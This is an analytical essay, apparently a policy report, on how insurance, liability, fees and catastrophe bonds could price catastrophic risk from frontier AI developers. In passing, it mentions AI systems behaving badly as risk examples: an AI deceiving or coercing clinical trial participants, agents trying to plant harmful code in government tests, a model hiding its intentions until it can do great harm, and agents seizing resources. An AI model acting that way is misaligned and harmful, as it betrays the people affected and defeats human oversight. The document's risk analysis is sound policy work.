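In 1976 the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed how insurers might separate such customers without measuring their risk. The insurer lets customers choose between a lot of cover at a high rate and a little cover at a low rate. Riskier customers value the extra cover more because they are more likely to need it, so they pay the high rate, while safer customers choose less cover.

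Here the insurer could offer $2 billion of cover for $40 million, or $500 million of cover for $2.5 million. The table adds each premium to the value the developer puts on the losses it would still bear.

| Illustrative choice | Total cost at 0.5% risk | Total cost at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| No cover | $12.5 million | $50 million |
| $500 million of cover for $2.5 million | $11.9 million | $40 million |
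| $2 billion of cover for $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |

The safer developer chooses the small policy. The riskier one is indifferent between the two, and would choose the large policy if the insurer slightly reduced the cover in the small one. Each now pays a price that matches its risk, but the safer developer has only a quarter of the cover it would have bought at a fair price.

Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that such a market may have no stable set of contracts. If fewer than one in 16 developers were risky, an insurer could attract everyone by selling full cover at a single price below $11.9 million. A rival could then draw away the safer developers by offering slightly less cover at a lower price, and the first insurer's premiums would no longer cover its expected claims. This is unlikely to matter for frontier AI, because one risky developer in a group of five is a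 much larger share than one in 16.

A bigger difficulty is that the method relies on developers knowing their own risk. If the riskier developer believed its risk was 0.5%, it would buy the small policy. The insurer would mistake the developer's overconfidence for safety and collect $2.5 million against an expected loss of $10 million.

The method also fails for developers that can't pay their losses. The small developer in the earlier example, with $500 million in assets and a 2% risk, wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily. It wouldn't buy the small policy either, because after a $2 billion catastrophe it would still owe the victims $1.5 billion and would lose everything it had. A developer with little or no cover may therefore be very safe or just have little to lose.

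### What drivers revealed by accepting a monitor

Insurers can also sort customers by offering a discount to those who agree to be monitored. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an early monitoring program at a large American car insurer, using records on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months to record how far they drove, whether they drove at night, how fast they went and how hard they braked. Customers who agreed got an average of 4.6% off their first premium, and a further discount or surcharge at renewal that depended on their monitoring score.

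Only about 10% to 20% of drivers, depending on the state and year, accepted and completed the monitoring. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period when the insurer was telling drivers what discount to expect and they could still leave without a penalty.

The drivers who finished monitoring were safer than the rest, partly because they drove more carefully while monitored. Relative to the trend among unmonitored drivers, they had about 30% fewer claims while fully monitored than afterwards. This extra care explains 64% of the gap in claims between the two groups in the first six months. Jin and Vasserman attribute the rest to selection, meaning that safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring. The scores still predicted claims after drivers returned the device. In the next period, the best-scoring fifth had 60% fewer claims than drivers who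 had opted out, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more.

This is strong evidence that monitoring can both improve behavior and reveal risk that an insurer couldn't otherwise see. But the 30% comes from comparing the same drivers during and after monitoring, so their driving got worse once the device was gone. The effect might also be smaller among drivers who refused monitoring, since they may be less able to change how they drive. Jin and Vasserman don't extend their estimate to those drivers.

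In theory, a voluntary monitoring program could reveal every developer's risk, because refusing would suggest high risk. Suppose four developers have pure premiums of $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million, and an insurer that can't tell them apart charges each $25 million. If monitoring is free, the two safest accept it so that they are charged their own pure premiums. The insurer would then charge the other two their average of $35 million, so the third accepts as well, and the insurer knows that the last one is the riskiest.

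The process stops early, however, because people dislike being monitored. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver needed to expect a gain of $93, or 12% of a year's premium, before accepting monitoring. The same share of the illustrative developer's $80 million premium would be $9.6 million. If monitoring cost each of the four developers that much in lost secrecy and staff time, the two safest would still accept, one after the other. The third would refuse, because accepting would cost it $39.6 million, including the cost of monitoring, and refusing would cost $35 million. The insurer would charge the two riskiest developers the same amount.

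A similar offer would reveal less about AI developers than it did about drivers. The car insurer could check its scores against thousands of claims, but an AI insurer might have four or five scores and no catastrophes to compare them with. It would learn how developers behaved but not how much to charge for each kind of behavior. A refusal would also be hard to interpret, because a careful developer might fear leaks to a competitor with the same insurer. The study's most useful lesson is probably that monitoring should last as long as the cover does. If developers relaxed after a six-month inspection ended, as drivers did after monitoring, the inspection would make them look safer than they would be for the rest of the policy.

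### What compulsory cover solves

A law could require every frontier developer to carry the $2 billion policy. Trout argued in 2024 that such a mandate eliminates adverse selection and keeps premiums down by spreading the risk more widely. In the opening example, the safer developer could no longer leave, so the insurer would collect $50 million from the pair, which equals its expected loss.

Compulsory cover also removes a reason for insurers to neglect safety. When cover is voluntary, an insurer that helps a customer become much safer may lose that customer, who no longer sees the need for insurance. Trout points out that under a mandate the customer has to keep buying.

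But the insurer still can't tell which developer is safer. The mandate has replaced adverse selection with a subsidy from the safer developer, which pays $15 million a year more than its expected loss, to the riskier one, which pays $15 million less. Neither would lower its premium by becoming safer.

Some adverse selection would also remain. Developers could choose how much cover to buy above the legal minimum, and the riskier ones would tend to buy more. Developers could also choose their insurer. If a rival insurer found out which of the two developers was safer, it could offer that one cover for $15 million and leave the first insurer covering a $40 million risk for $25 million. A single insurer would avoid this problem, but it would have no competitor to correct its mistakes.

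Rich developers could avoid having an outside insurer price their risk by using a captive, an insurer they own. Trout expects the largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, would do so if the law allowed it. Big corporations commonly use captives, partly because captives have lower overheads, avoid an outside insurer's markup and require less disclosure from the parent.

A pure captive can preserve a developer's incentive to take care, because a developer that can pay $2 billion and insures itself still bears the whole loss. A flat-price policy from an outside insurer would remove that incentive. But a captive provides no independent check on the developer's estimate of the risk. If the developer is overconfident, its captive can charge $2 million for a $20 million risk, and nobody outside the company has a financial reason to correct the error. The captive also has no reason to pay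 for safety research that would mostly benefit competitors.

### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares a mandate he thinks would fail with one he thinks could work.

| | The mandate Trout rejects | The mandate Trout favors |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
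| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for harms such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
| Eligible insurers | Any, including pure captives | Only those with a high financial rating, and no pure captives |

He predicts that several specialist insurers would compete to sell the low-limit policies. They would exclude catastrophes where they could, put little effort into modelling the risk and learn the right price from claims as they came in. That works for chatbot errors, but insurers learn far too slowly from catastrophes to price them this way.

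The mandate Trout favors has the opposite problem, because insurers may all decline to sell the cover. He reports from conversations with insurers that a few might offer limits of a few hundred million dollars at an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million on a $300 million policy. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. He thinks insurers probably wouldn't offer limits much above $500 million.

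These figures are informal, and Trout doesn't name the insurers, but they fit the public evidence, since the largest reported cover for a frontier developer is OpenAI's $300 million. The illustrative $80 million premium is 4% of the policy's $2 billion limit, so it may well be too low, but nobody quoted Trout a rate for a policy that large.

Trout proposes that policymakers encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if they don't. A joint underwriting association is a pool through which insurers provide cover that the ordinary market won't sell, and which the law can force them to join. American Nuclear Insurers began in a similar way. Trout expects a mutual to charge much less than a pool because the mutual returns any surplus to its members.

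He may overstate the saving, because a mutual needs capital too. Suppose five developers, each with a 1% risk, form a mutual that gives each of them $2 billion of cover. If the mutual held $2 billion, enough for one catastrophe, the capital would cost $160 million a year at 8%, or $32 million per member, only a little less than the $40 million in the original premium. A flaw shared by all five could also lead to $10 billion of claims in the same year. Frontier developers need help with large losses, but Leung and colleagues consider member-owned insurers plausible mainly for keeping routine losses and buying reinsurance for larger ones, and only where members have similar AI risks.

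*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is more hopeful about ordinary insurers. It predicts that AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry builds shared incident data, risk models and standards. It still expects societal-scale risks to need special institutions, possibly including a mutual for frontier developers.

### Who should set the price

Whoever sets a developer's price needs to know what the developer is doing, be free of its influence, and be willing to charge the worst performer more.

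| Who sets the price | Access to information | Independence from developers | Willingness to charge the worst performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing insurers | Limited to what customers agree to show | Moderate | Weak if a rival will charge less |
| Mutual | Potentially the best | Poor | Depends on which members control it |
| Compulsory insurers' pool | Good if the law lets it inspect | Good | Strong |
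| Government agency | Strong legal powers, less expertise | Depends on politics | Strong in law, uncertain in practice |

Competing insurers may not look very hard for bad risks, even though their own money is at stake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which almost half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, judged their customers' handling of AI risk to be adequate. In another survey, only 20% of businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys may cover different companies, but the gap suggests that underwriters are too trusting.

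Competition also makes it harder to charge the worst performers more. In the driver study, the insurer rarely surcharged monitored drivers. Jin and Vasserman suggest this was because drivers who earned no discount were especially sensitive to price and could switch to a competitor that hadn't seen their scores. A developer with a bad audit could also switch to an insurer that hadn't seen it.

Making insurers share their data would stop this, but would give them less reason to collect any. Jin and Vasserman simulated a rule that required the car insurer to publish its monitoring data. The insurer's most profitable discount for new volunteers fell from 22.1% to 8.3%, because competitors could now pick out the safe drivers without paying to monitor them. The share of the market under monitoring fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. If competing AI insurers had to share audits, it would therefore make sense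 for them to share the cost too, for example through a common rating bureau.

A mutual owned by AI developers could know more about their risks than other insurers could. Trout suggests that developers lend it engineers, as nuclear operators have done for inspections in their industry. He writes that scholars agree that mutuals prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers, and that nearly all the prominent successes of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals. Frontier developers might be less open with one another than the members of those mutuals, because the details an inspector needs are often the ones competitors most want.

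The bigger concern is that developers would own the insurer that assesses their risk. Suppose a mutual has four members with pure premiums of $10 million each and one with a pure premium of $40 million. A flat price would be $16 million each, so the four safer members would each save $6 million by voting to charge according to risk. If three of the five had pure premiums of $40 million instead, the flat price would be $28 million, and those three would each save $12 million by keeping it. A mutual would therefore be least likely to price by risk when most of its members were dangerous. Its members could also overcharge a new competitor that was required by law to buy cover from the mutual.

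A compulsory pool avoids both problems because developers don't own it and the worst performer can't take its business elsewhere. It could overcharge everyone, so a regulator would have to review its rates. Its insurers would also have less expertise than a mutual and might resent having to take part. Trout ranks the pool second to a mutual because he expects it to invest less in preventing losses. The pool seems the better choice for setting prices alone, and it could still hire engineers who have worked for developers.

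A government agency could demand records, inspect a developer without its consent, and set a charge for harm above any policy limit. But it wouldn't lose money by charging too little, and it might hesitate to penalize a company that the government relied on. It could also settle for a price that is easy to collect. Trout gives the example of the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which the US government finances mainly through a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. A careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one, and Trout expects funds of this kind to produce the worst moral hazard.

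An agency might do more good by supplying data than by setting prices. CSIS recommends a federal AI incident database modelled on aviation's reporting system. It considers this the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on.

### Insurers or hired verifiers

Some lawmakers want private auditors, rather than insurers, to assess developers. Under these plans, the government licenses independent verification organizations, and developers choose one and pay it to certify them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five of these organizations.

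Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that these organizations would compete by being lenient. Weil compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave high ratings to bad securities and were chosen and paid by the companies selling them. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's license, but recognizing one would take much of the expertise the government was trying to hire.

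His alternative is compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would do the verification themselves or hire specialists, and the government would only set the minimum cover and make sure that insurers could pay. Policies would run for a year. The insurer would reassess the developer after a new frontier training run, a release of model weights or the appearance of an unexpected capability.

An insurer has a much stronger incentive than a verifier to assess risk accurately. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million for certifying a developer as a 0.5% annual risk when its true risk is 2%. Unless someone discovers the mistake, the verifier loses nothing. An insurer that made the same mistake on a $2 billion policy would undercharge by $30 million a year.

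Weil is right that this gives insurers a better reason to be accurate, but he is too confident that competition would make them accurate. He writes that an insurer pays in claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. When catastrophes are rare, an insurer that charges too much loses the client now, while one that charges too little might not pay claims for decades. An underwriter whose pay depends on each year's results could profit from an underpriced policy and leave long before the loss. Insurers would therefore face some of the same pressure towards leniency as verifiers, especially if several insurers were competing.

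He accepts that in the most extreme catastrophes insurers would have little more at stake than a paid auditor, because they couldn't pay for those either. He would therefore make them disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't cover. He also argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as stronger containment and better security for model files, would largely prevent worse disasters too. This is plausible for a breakout like the Hugging Face attack, but less so for a model that hides its intentions until it can do great harm, since it might not cause any smaller losses first for an insurer to prevent.

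Weil and Trout also disagree about what should happen if developers can't get insured. Weil thinks the system is working as it should if a developer can't afford the premium for its activities. Trout says that halting AI development because nobody sells the cover would be a pyrrhic victory. Each is right about a different case, since a very high premium may reflect a high risk, but if no insurer has $2 billion to commit, the law would stop careful and reckless developers alike.

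### Sharing the losses above the limit

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when one developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the others should have to pay the rest. He bases the idea on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor. This would give developers a reason to watch one another and perhaps to form mutuals, which could offer more cover to members with better safety practices.

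Suppose one of five developers has a 1% annual chance of causing $50 billion of harm and can pay $10 billion. If the other four split the remaining $40 billion equally, each faces an expected bill of $100 million a year for that competitor's risk, which is more than the whole illustrative premium. Halving the risk would save each of them $50 million a year, a far stronger incentive than any likely surcharge. However, each would prefer that another did the work, since all four would benefit equally.

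Friedman would base each developer's share on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These measures reflect a developer's size much more than the care it takes. A developer that doubled its safety staff would owe the same share, and could reduce it only by becoming smaller. To reward developers that are safer than others of the same size, the formula would need something like the near-miss rates or audits discussed earlier.

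Friedman limits moral hazard mainly by having the other developers pay nothing until the responsible developer has used up everything it has. In the example, that developer still loses its $10 billion, so it has as much reason to be careful as before. He considers a lower threshold in case society needs the developer to survive, perhaps because it is close to a safety breakthrough. With a threshold of $2 billion, however, its competitors would pay $8 billion that it could have paid itself, and many developers would claim to be indispensable.

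The plan also assumes that the other developers can pay. A sudden bill of $10 billion each could bankrupt the weaker ones, and a flaw they all shared could leave none of them solvent. As Friedman points out, the plan achieves little if courts rarely hold developers liable.

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would bring in the government earlier. He proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance for rare, extreme losses. He draws on the government's role in nuclear, terrorism, flood and crop insurance. Federal reinsurance would ease the shortage of cover that Trout expects, because private insurers could sell a $2 billion policy without holding all the capital for it.

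Splitting the loss can also weaken the developer's incentive to reduce risk. Suppose private insurers keep the first $500 million of the illustrative policy and the government reinsures the other $1.5 billion for a flat fee. A safety measure that halves the developer's 1% risk would then reduce its pure premium by $2.5 million instead of $10 million, so the developer would no longer spend $6 million on it. The government could restore the incentive by tying its fee to the developer's safety score. The industry pool would have a similar problem if it split losses evenly. Insurers can price recurring losses most accurately for each developer, so the pool should charge members according to their own records.

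Getting political support may be harder than designing a good formula. Leung and colleagues judge that a government backstop like the one for terrorism has the greatest capacity to cover extreme losses but is the least likely to be adopted soon, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one. Congress created the terrorism program only in 2002, after the September 11 attacks.

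## Charging for losses that nobody could pay

Under experience rating, an insurer collects the surcharge after a loss, so the policyholder must still be in business to pay it. In the earlier example, a catastrophe adds $18.8 million a year to the developer's pure premium, but nobody pays that if the developer goes bankrupt. A developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has no reason to fear the surcharge. Insurers would at least learn something about its competitors from the loss. If the loss bankrupted the insurers too, other people could still learn from it, but the victims would go unpaid.

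Nobody would survive human extinction to learn from it, so a developer with a 1% annual chance of causing it and one with a 0.001% chance would both have clean records whenever an insurer checked. Both would get the same discount every year. Philosophers disagree about how far survival counts as evidence of safety in such cases, but no insurer could ever see a record that justified a surcharge.

Liability fails long before that point because developers are judgment-proof for the largest harms. Suppose the illustrative developer can pay at most $10 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but the developer's expected bill is only $10,000. To make the developer bear the other $990,000, someone would have to charge it before the catastrophe.

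### Punitive damages for a smaller harm

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would collect that charge through lawsuits over smaller harms. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a new use for punitive damages, which a court can add to a victim's compensation. A developer would owe them if its system caused a harm the developer could pay for, in a way that revealed a risk of a harm too large for it to pay for. His usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, can't recruit enough people honestly, and deceives or coerces them into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The system could have done far more damage with more ambitious goals.

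If only one kind of smaller harm is related to the catastrophe, the logic is:

punitive damages = expected harm from the catastrophe ÷ chance of the smaller harm

A one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected harm of $1 million. If the smaller harm has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the award must be $1 million ÷ 0.001, or $1 billion. The developer then pays $1 million on average. Halving the risk of the catastrophe would save it $500,000.

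Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a fuller formula for cases with several plaintiffs and several kinds of harm:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for. CP is the harm that this plaintiff suffered, and CT is the total payable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the payable harms.

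If the smaller harm in the example costs one plaintiff $10 million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, CT is $10,000. CP ÷ CT is then 1,000, and the award is again $1 billion. Adding billing errors that also have an expected cost of $10,000 but no connection to the catastrophe doubles CT. But the average EA falls to 0.5, so the award for the first harm stays at $1 billion and the billing errors lead to no punitive damages.

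The award depends on how juries calculate CT. Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests that a jury could estimate it from the harm the system has done. In that case, CP and CT would both be $10 million, and the award would be $1 million. The developer would pay that only one time in a thousand, so its expected payment would be $1,000 instead of $1 million.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives an example with the same gap. A hundred trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that the system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages. This total is right only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance was 10%, the total would have to be $20 billion for the developer to face the whole risk.

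The developer must also be able to pay the award. Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this requirement limits what punitive damages can do when near misses are scarce. The table shows the effect for a $1 trillion catastrophe and an illustrative developer that can pay at most $10 billion.

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Award needed | Award the developer could pay | Share of the expected harm it faces |
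|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| 100 | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 10 | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| 1 | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Weil gives reasons to expect some near misses. A system might aim only to finish its trial and be indifferent to getting caught, or it might try to seize resources and fail. He also argues that expecting such lawsuits could be enough to make developers careful, but he agrees that dangers that give no warning would need other policies.

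A developer could also try to prevent the smaller harm that would serve as a warning, without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If it halved only the chance of the smaller harm, a jury that used the formula correctly would double the award to $2 billion, and the developer would save nothing. If it eliminated the smaller harm, it would never pay, although the risk of catastrophe would be unchanged. Weil recognizes this problem in his replies to comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants juries to give heavy weight to EP. That helps them choose among lawsuits, but it doesn't help when there is no smaller harm to sue over.

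A lawsuit over a near miss also requires a victim. Hugging Face could have sued over the July 2026 break-in. But when agents tried to plant harmful code during the UK government's tests, they caused no known harm, so probably nobody could have claimed damages.

### Trout's objections and Weil's answers

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that Weil's proposal may violate the constitutional right to due process, which the US Supreme Court has used to limit punitive damages. In a 2003 case reproduced in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*, the Court reversed a punitive award of $145 million to plaintiffs with $1 million in compensation, and indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The $1 billion award in the example is 100 times the compensation, and the award in Weil's clinical trial is 200 times. In *Philip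 Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's damages would mostly reflect harm to people outside the lawsuit that never happened.

Weil concedes that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on unrealized risks, and that courts normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. He doubts that judges will change these rules on their own and would prefer legislation. Because a statute would warn developers in advance, he thinks it could satisfy much of the Court's concern about fair notice. But it wouldn't obviously solve the problems of the ratio or of harm to outsiders, and a legislature can't override the Constitution. Trout seems right that the plan could fail in court.

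Trout also expects juries' estimates to be inconsistent and to ignore much of the available information. Weil answers that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed and would hear experts from both sides. Juries wouldn't have to be right every time, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average.

That defence works for random errors but not for a consistent mistake such as leaving out the chance of the near miss. Hindsight also helps less than Weil implies. Under his own rule, a jury should use the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated before the harm, and shouldn't raise it because the harm occurred. The failure can show which dangers to investigate, but the jury must still estimate how likely they were.

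Weil suggests that evaluators break that estimate into two parts: the chance that a model is capable of causing a particular catastrophe, and the chance that a capable model would cause it. If those chances were 1% and 1 in 10,000, the combined risk would be one in a million. An expert who put the second chance at 1 in 1,000 would raise the award in the example from $1 billion to $10 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula based on how many warning signs on a checklist a system shows. Weil considers that arbitrary because many of the signs are matters of degree, but he would welcome a better formula that left juries with less to decide.

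Trout's last objection is that the threat of damages is too remote and noisy to guide developers, who may find good lawyers a safer investment than precautions. The arithmetic supports him, because a developer pays for a legal defence only after a near miss but must pay for precautions whether or not one occurs. Suppose a $100 million defence would cut the chance of having to pay the $1 billion award from 100% to 40%. If the chance of a near miss is one in a thousand, the defence has an expected cost of $100,000 and an expected saving of $600,000.

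Weil proposes compulsory insurance with coverage limits that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurer would start charging for possible damages awards as soon as the developer deployed the model. This would give the developer an earlier price signal, but insurers would have to predict jury decisions as well as the model's behavior.

The idea still has supporters. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic, uninsurable risks from AI, and Weil was due to present his proposal again in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026). But the summary of a model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) mentions no charge for near misses. The bill would make frontier developers liable without proof of carelessness only after a catastrophe, such as one that causes 100 deaths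 or $1 billion in property damage. The clinical trial in Weil's example would probably fall below the bill's thresholds. By his reasoning, the bill could deter a $1 trillion disaster little more than it deters a $5 billion one.

### A fee for every training run

Trout would charge developers before anything went wrong. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms, would have to join a government indemnity program. A government agency would estimate how much various disasters would cost, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely they were. The fee for each training run would reflect both estimates.

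For a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss, the fee would be $1 million. The developer would pay that for certain, whereas under Weil's plan it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $1 billion. The fee doesn't require a near miss, a victim or a trial, and it works even for a developer that could never pay $1 billion.

The government couldn't compensate anyone for extinction either, as Trout acknowledges, so for the worst risks the fee is really a tax. Weil supports such taxes for carbon emissions, where every ton does the same damage. He doubts they suit AI, because two models of the same size can carry very different risks and nobody can reliably measure those risks in advance.

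Small differences in the estimated probability of extinction would completely change the policy. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, according to Weil's interviewer, so eight billion lives would be worth $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them would justify a fee of $80 billion for one training run, which is four times the illustrative developer's annual revenue and would be close to a ban. At one in a billion, the fee would be $80 million, a manageable expense equal to the developer's illustrative premium. It's hard to imagine evidence that could tell the two risks apart.

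### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Trout wants to use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004, to pay experts for honest estimates. Forecasters' rewards usually depend on how well their predictions match what happens, but nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. Prelec's method instead compares respondents' answers with one another. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the other respondents will give each possible answer.

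The score has two parts:

information score = log(actual share giving your answer ÷ average predicted share)

prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × log(your predicted share ÷ actual share)

The average in the first formula is a geometric mean, and the logarithms are natural. A respondent's total score is the information score plus the prediction score, and the organizer can multiply the prediction score by a chosen weight.

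Suppose the survey asks whether the risk from a certain size of model is above or below one in a million, and everyone predicts that 20% of respondents will say "above".

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above one in a million | 30% | 20% | log(1.5) = 0.41 |
| Below one in a million | 70% | 80% | log(0.875) = −0.13 |

Those who answered "above" score better because their answer was more common than people expected. Everyone's prediction score is 0.3 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.3) + 0.7 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.7), or about −0.03. The maximum is zero, for a perfect prediction. If the prediction score has a weight of 1, the total is 0.38 for those who answered "above" and −0.16 for everyone else.

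Respondents expect to score higher by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose respondents who think the risk is above one in a million expect 35% of people to answer "above", while those who think it is below expect only 15% to do so. The average prediction is then between 15% and 35%. Someone in the first group therefore expects "above" to be more common than the average prediction, and expects a positive score for answering "above". By the same reasoning, someone in the second group expects to do better by answering "below".

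This works only if respondents believe that enough of the others will be honest. Trout says that the available studies are consistent with the theory but that more tests are needed.

### Honest answers and accurate fees

The method pays experts for information about what experts believe and never checks those beliefs against events. If nearly all the experts relied on the same mistaken theory, they could answer honestly, earn good scores and set a fee a hundred times too low. By Trout's own account, the Rasmussen report estimated reactor risk less accurately than insurers did, and a survey of the report's specialists might have been no more accurate.

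Respondents who collude can score higher than honest ones. Suppose 20 of 100 experts secretly agree to say that the risk is zero, and everyone predicts that only 1% will give that answer. Because 20% actually give it, each of them earns an information score of log(20), or about 3.0. Even after losing about 0.4 for a bad prediction, they score higher than anyone in the honest example. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and stop participants from running their own surveys of experts just before the official one. These rules are sensible, but frontier AI experts are a small community and already know a lot about one another's opinions.

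Developers would take part in the survey and would want low estimates. If a low answer cut a developer's $50 million fee by 1%, the reward for honesty would have to exceed $500,000. Trout suggests raising the rewards dramatically or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. He points out that under the second option, each developer could gain by breaking an agreement to give low answers, because a high answer would raise only its competitors' fees. But that also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the risk. He would limit their influence by having independent experts greatly outnumber them.

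The choice of question matters even more for safety. In his sample survey question, Trout asks how likely a disaster is from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power, and he recommends basing the fee on that amount. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one use the same amount, but their models have a 0.5 and a 1.5 in a million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. If experts estimate the risk for that amount at one in a million, both developers pay $1 million. The careless one would save nothing by copying the other's precautions unless experts lowered their estimate for the whole industry.

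Trout criticizes the government's nuclear indemnity fees for a similar reason. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen the plant's size. A fee based on computing power would have the same weakness.

The survey would track a developer's performance only if it included questions about that developer, such as how likely a disaster is if this company trains this model with its current safeguards. The fees in the example would then be $500,000 and $1.5 million. Independent experts could answer well only if they knew about the safeguards, perhaps from audits and incident reports. Trout's proposal is attractive partly because developers could reveal what their private information implies about risk without sharing the information itself. But the most revealing answers about a developer would come from its own staff,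 and Trout might exclude those answers when setting its fee.

He would spend the revenue on safety research through quadratic financing, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If five developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $25 million, with the government adding $20 million. One developer giving $5 million would attract no public money. It could cheat by splitting its gift among five subsidiaries, so the program would have to check who was really paying. Quadratic financing could reward useful research even if the fee did little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

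### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers describes catastrophe bonds in which private investors take on the risk. They pay money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon, that works like an insurance premium. If a specified AI disaster occurs, the company releases some or all of the money to cover the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends. Victims don't have to rely on an insurer's finances, because the money has already been set aside.

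The proposal starts from a guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and adds four to six times that amount to compensate them for the risk, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. A $2 billion bond would then cost the illustrative developer $200 million to $280 million a year, compared with $80 million for its insurance policy. If the expected loss were 1%, as in the policy, the same method would give $100 million to $140 million a year.

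The first bonds would be much smaller. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even then, the bonds would pay for less than 1% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

To encourage safety, each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which an independent body would calculate from evaluations and audits. This would be a performance-contingent charge, with all the measurement problems of near misses and tests. The strength of the incentive would also depend on the size of the bond. If the index could move the coupon between 10% and 14%, the safest developer would pay $4 million a year less than the riskiest on a $100 million bond. That saving wouldn't cover the $6 million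 safety measure in the earlier example. On a $500 million bond, the saving could reach $20 million.

The rules for a payout also affect the incentive.

| What triggers a payout | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court award | Connects the payment to proven responsibility | Victims may wait years |
| A measured event, such as an agent gaining a set amount of resources | Fast | The event may not match the harm |
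| Total AI losses across the industry | No argument over who caused them | Weakens each developer's reason to be careful |

AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two triggers, so that a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court decision releases it. With the industry-wide trigger, investors in the most careful developer's bond could lose their money because of a competitor's accident, so they would want almost the same return from every developer, apart from any surcharge set by the index.

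Investors probably don't know enough to price these bonds well. The 2% expected loss is the proposal's own estimate, and the true figure couldn't be worked out from the market price. A 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 2% plus 10 percentage points for risk, but it could also mean 4% plus 8 points, or 1% plus 11. AI Frontiers says that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this could show that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It could also show that investors distrusted the index or feared losing money on the bond just as their technology shares collapsed. The proposal suggests that investors hedge by betting against those shares, which would help in a severe crash but not in a disaster that closed the markets.

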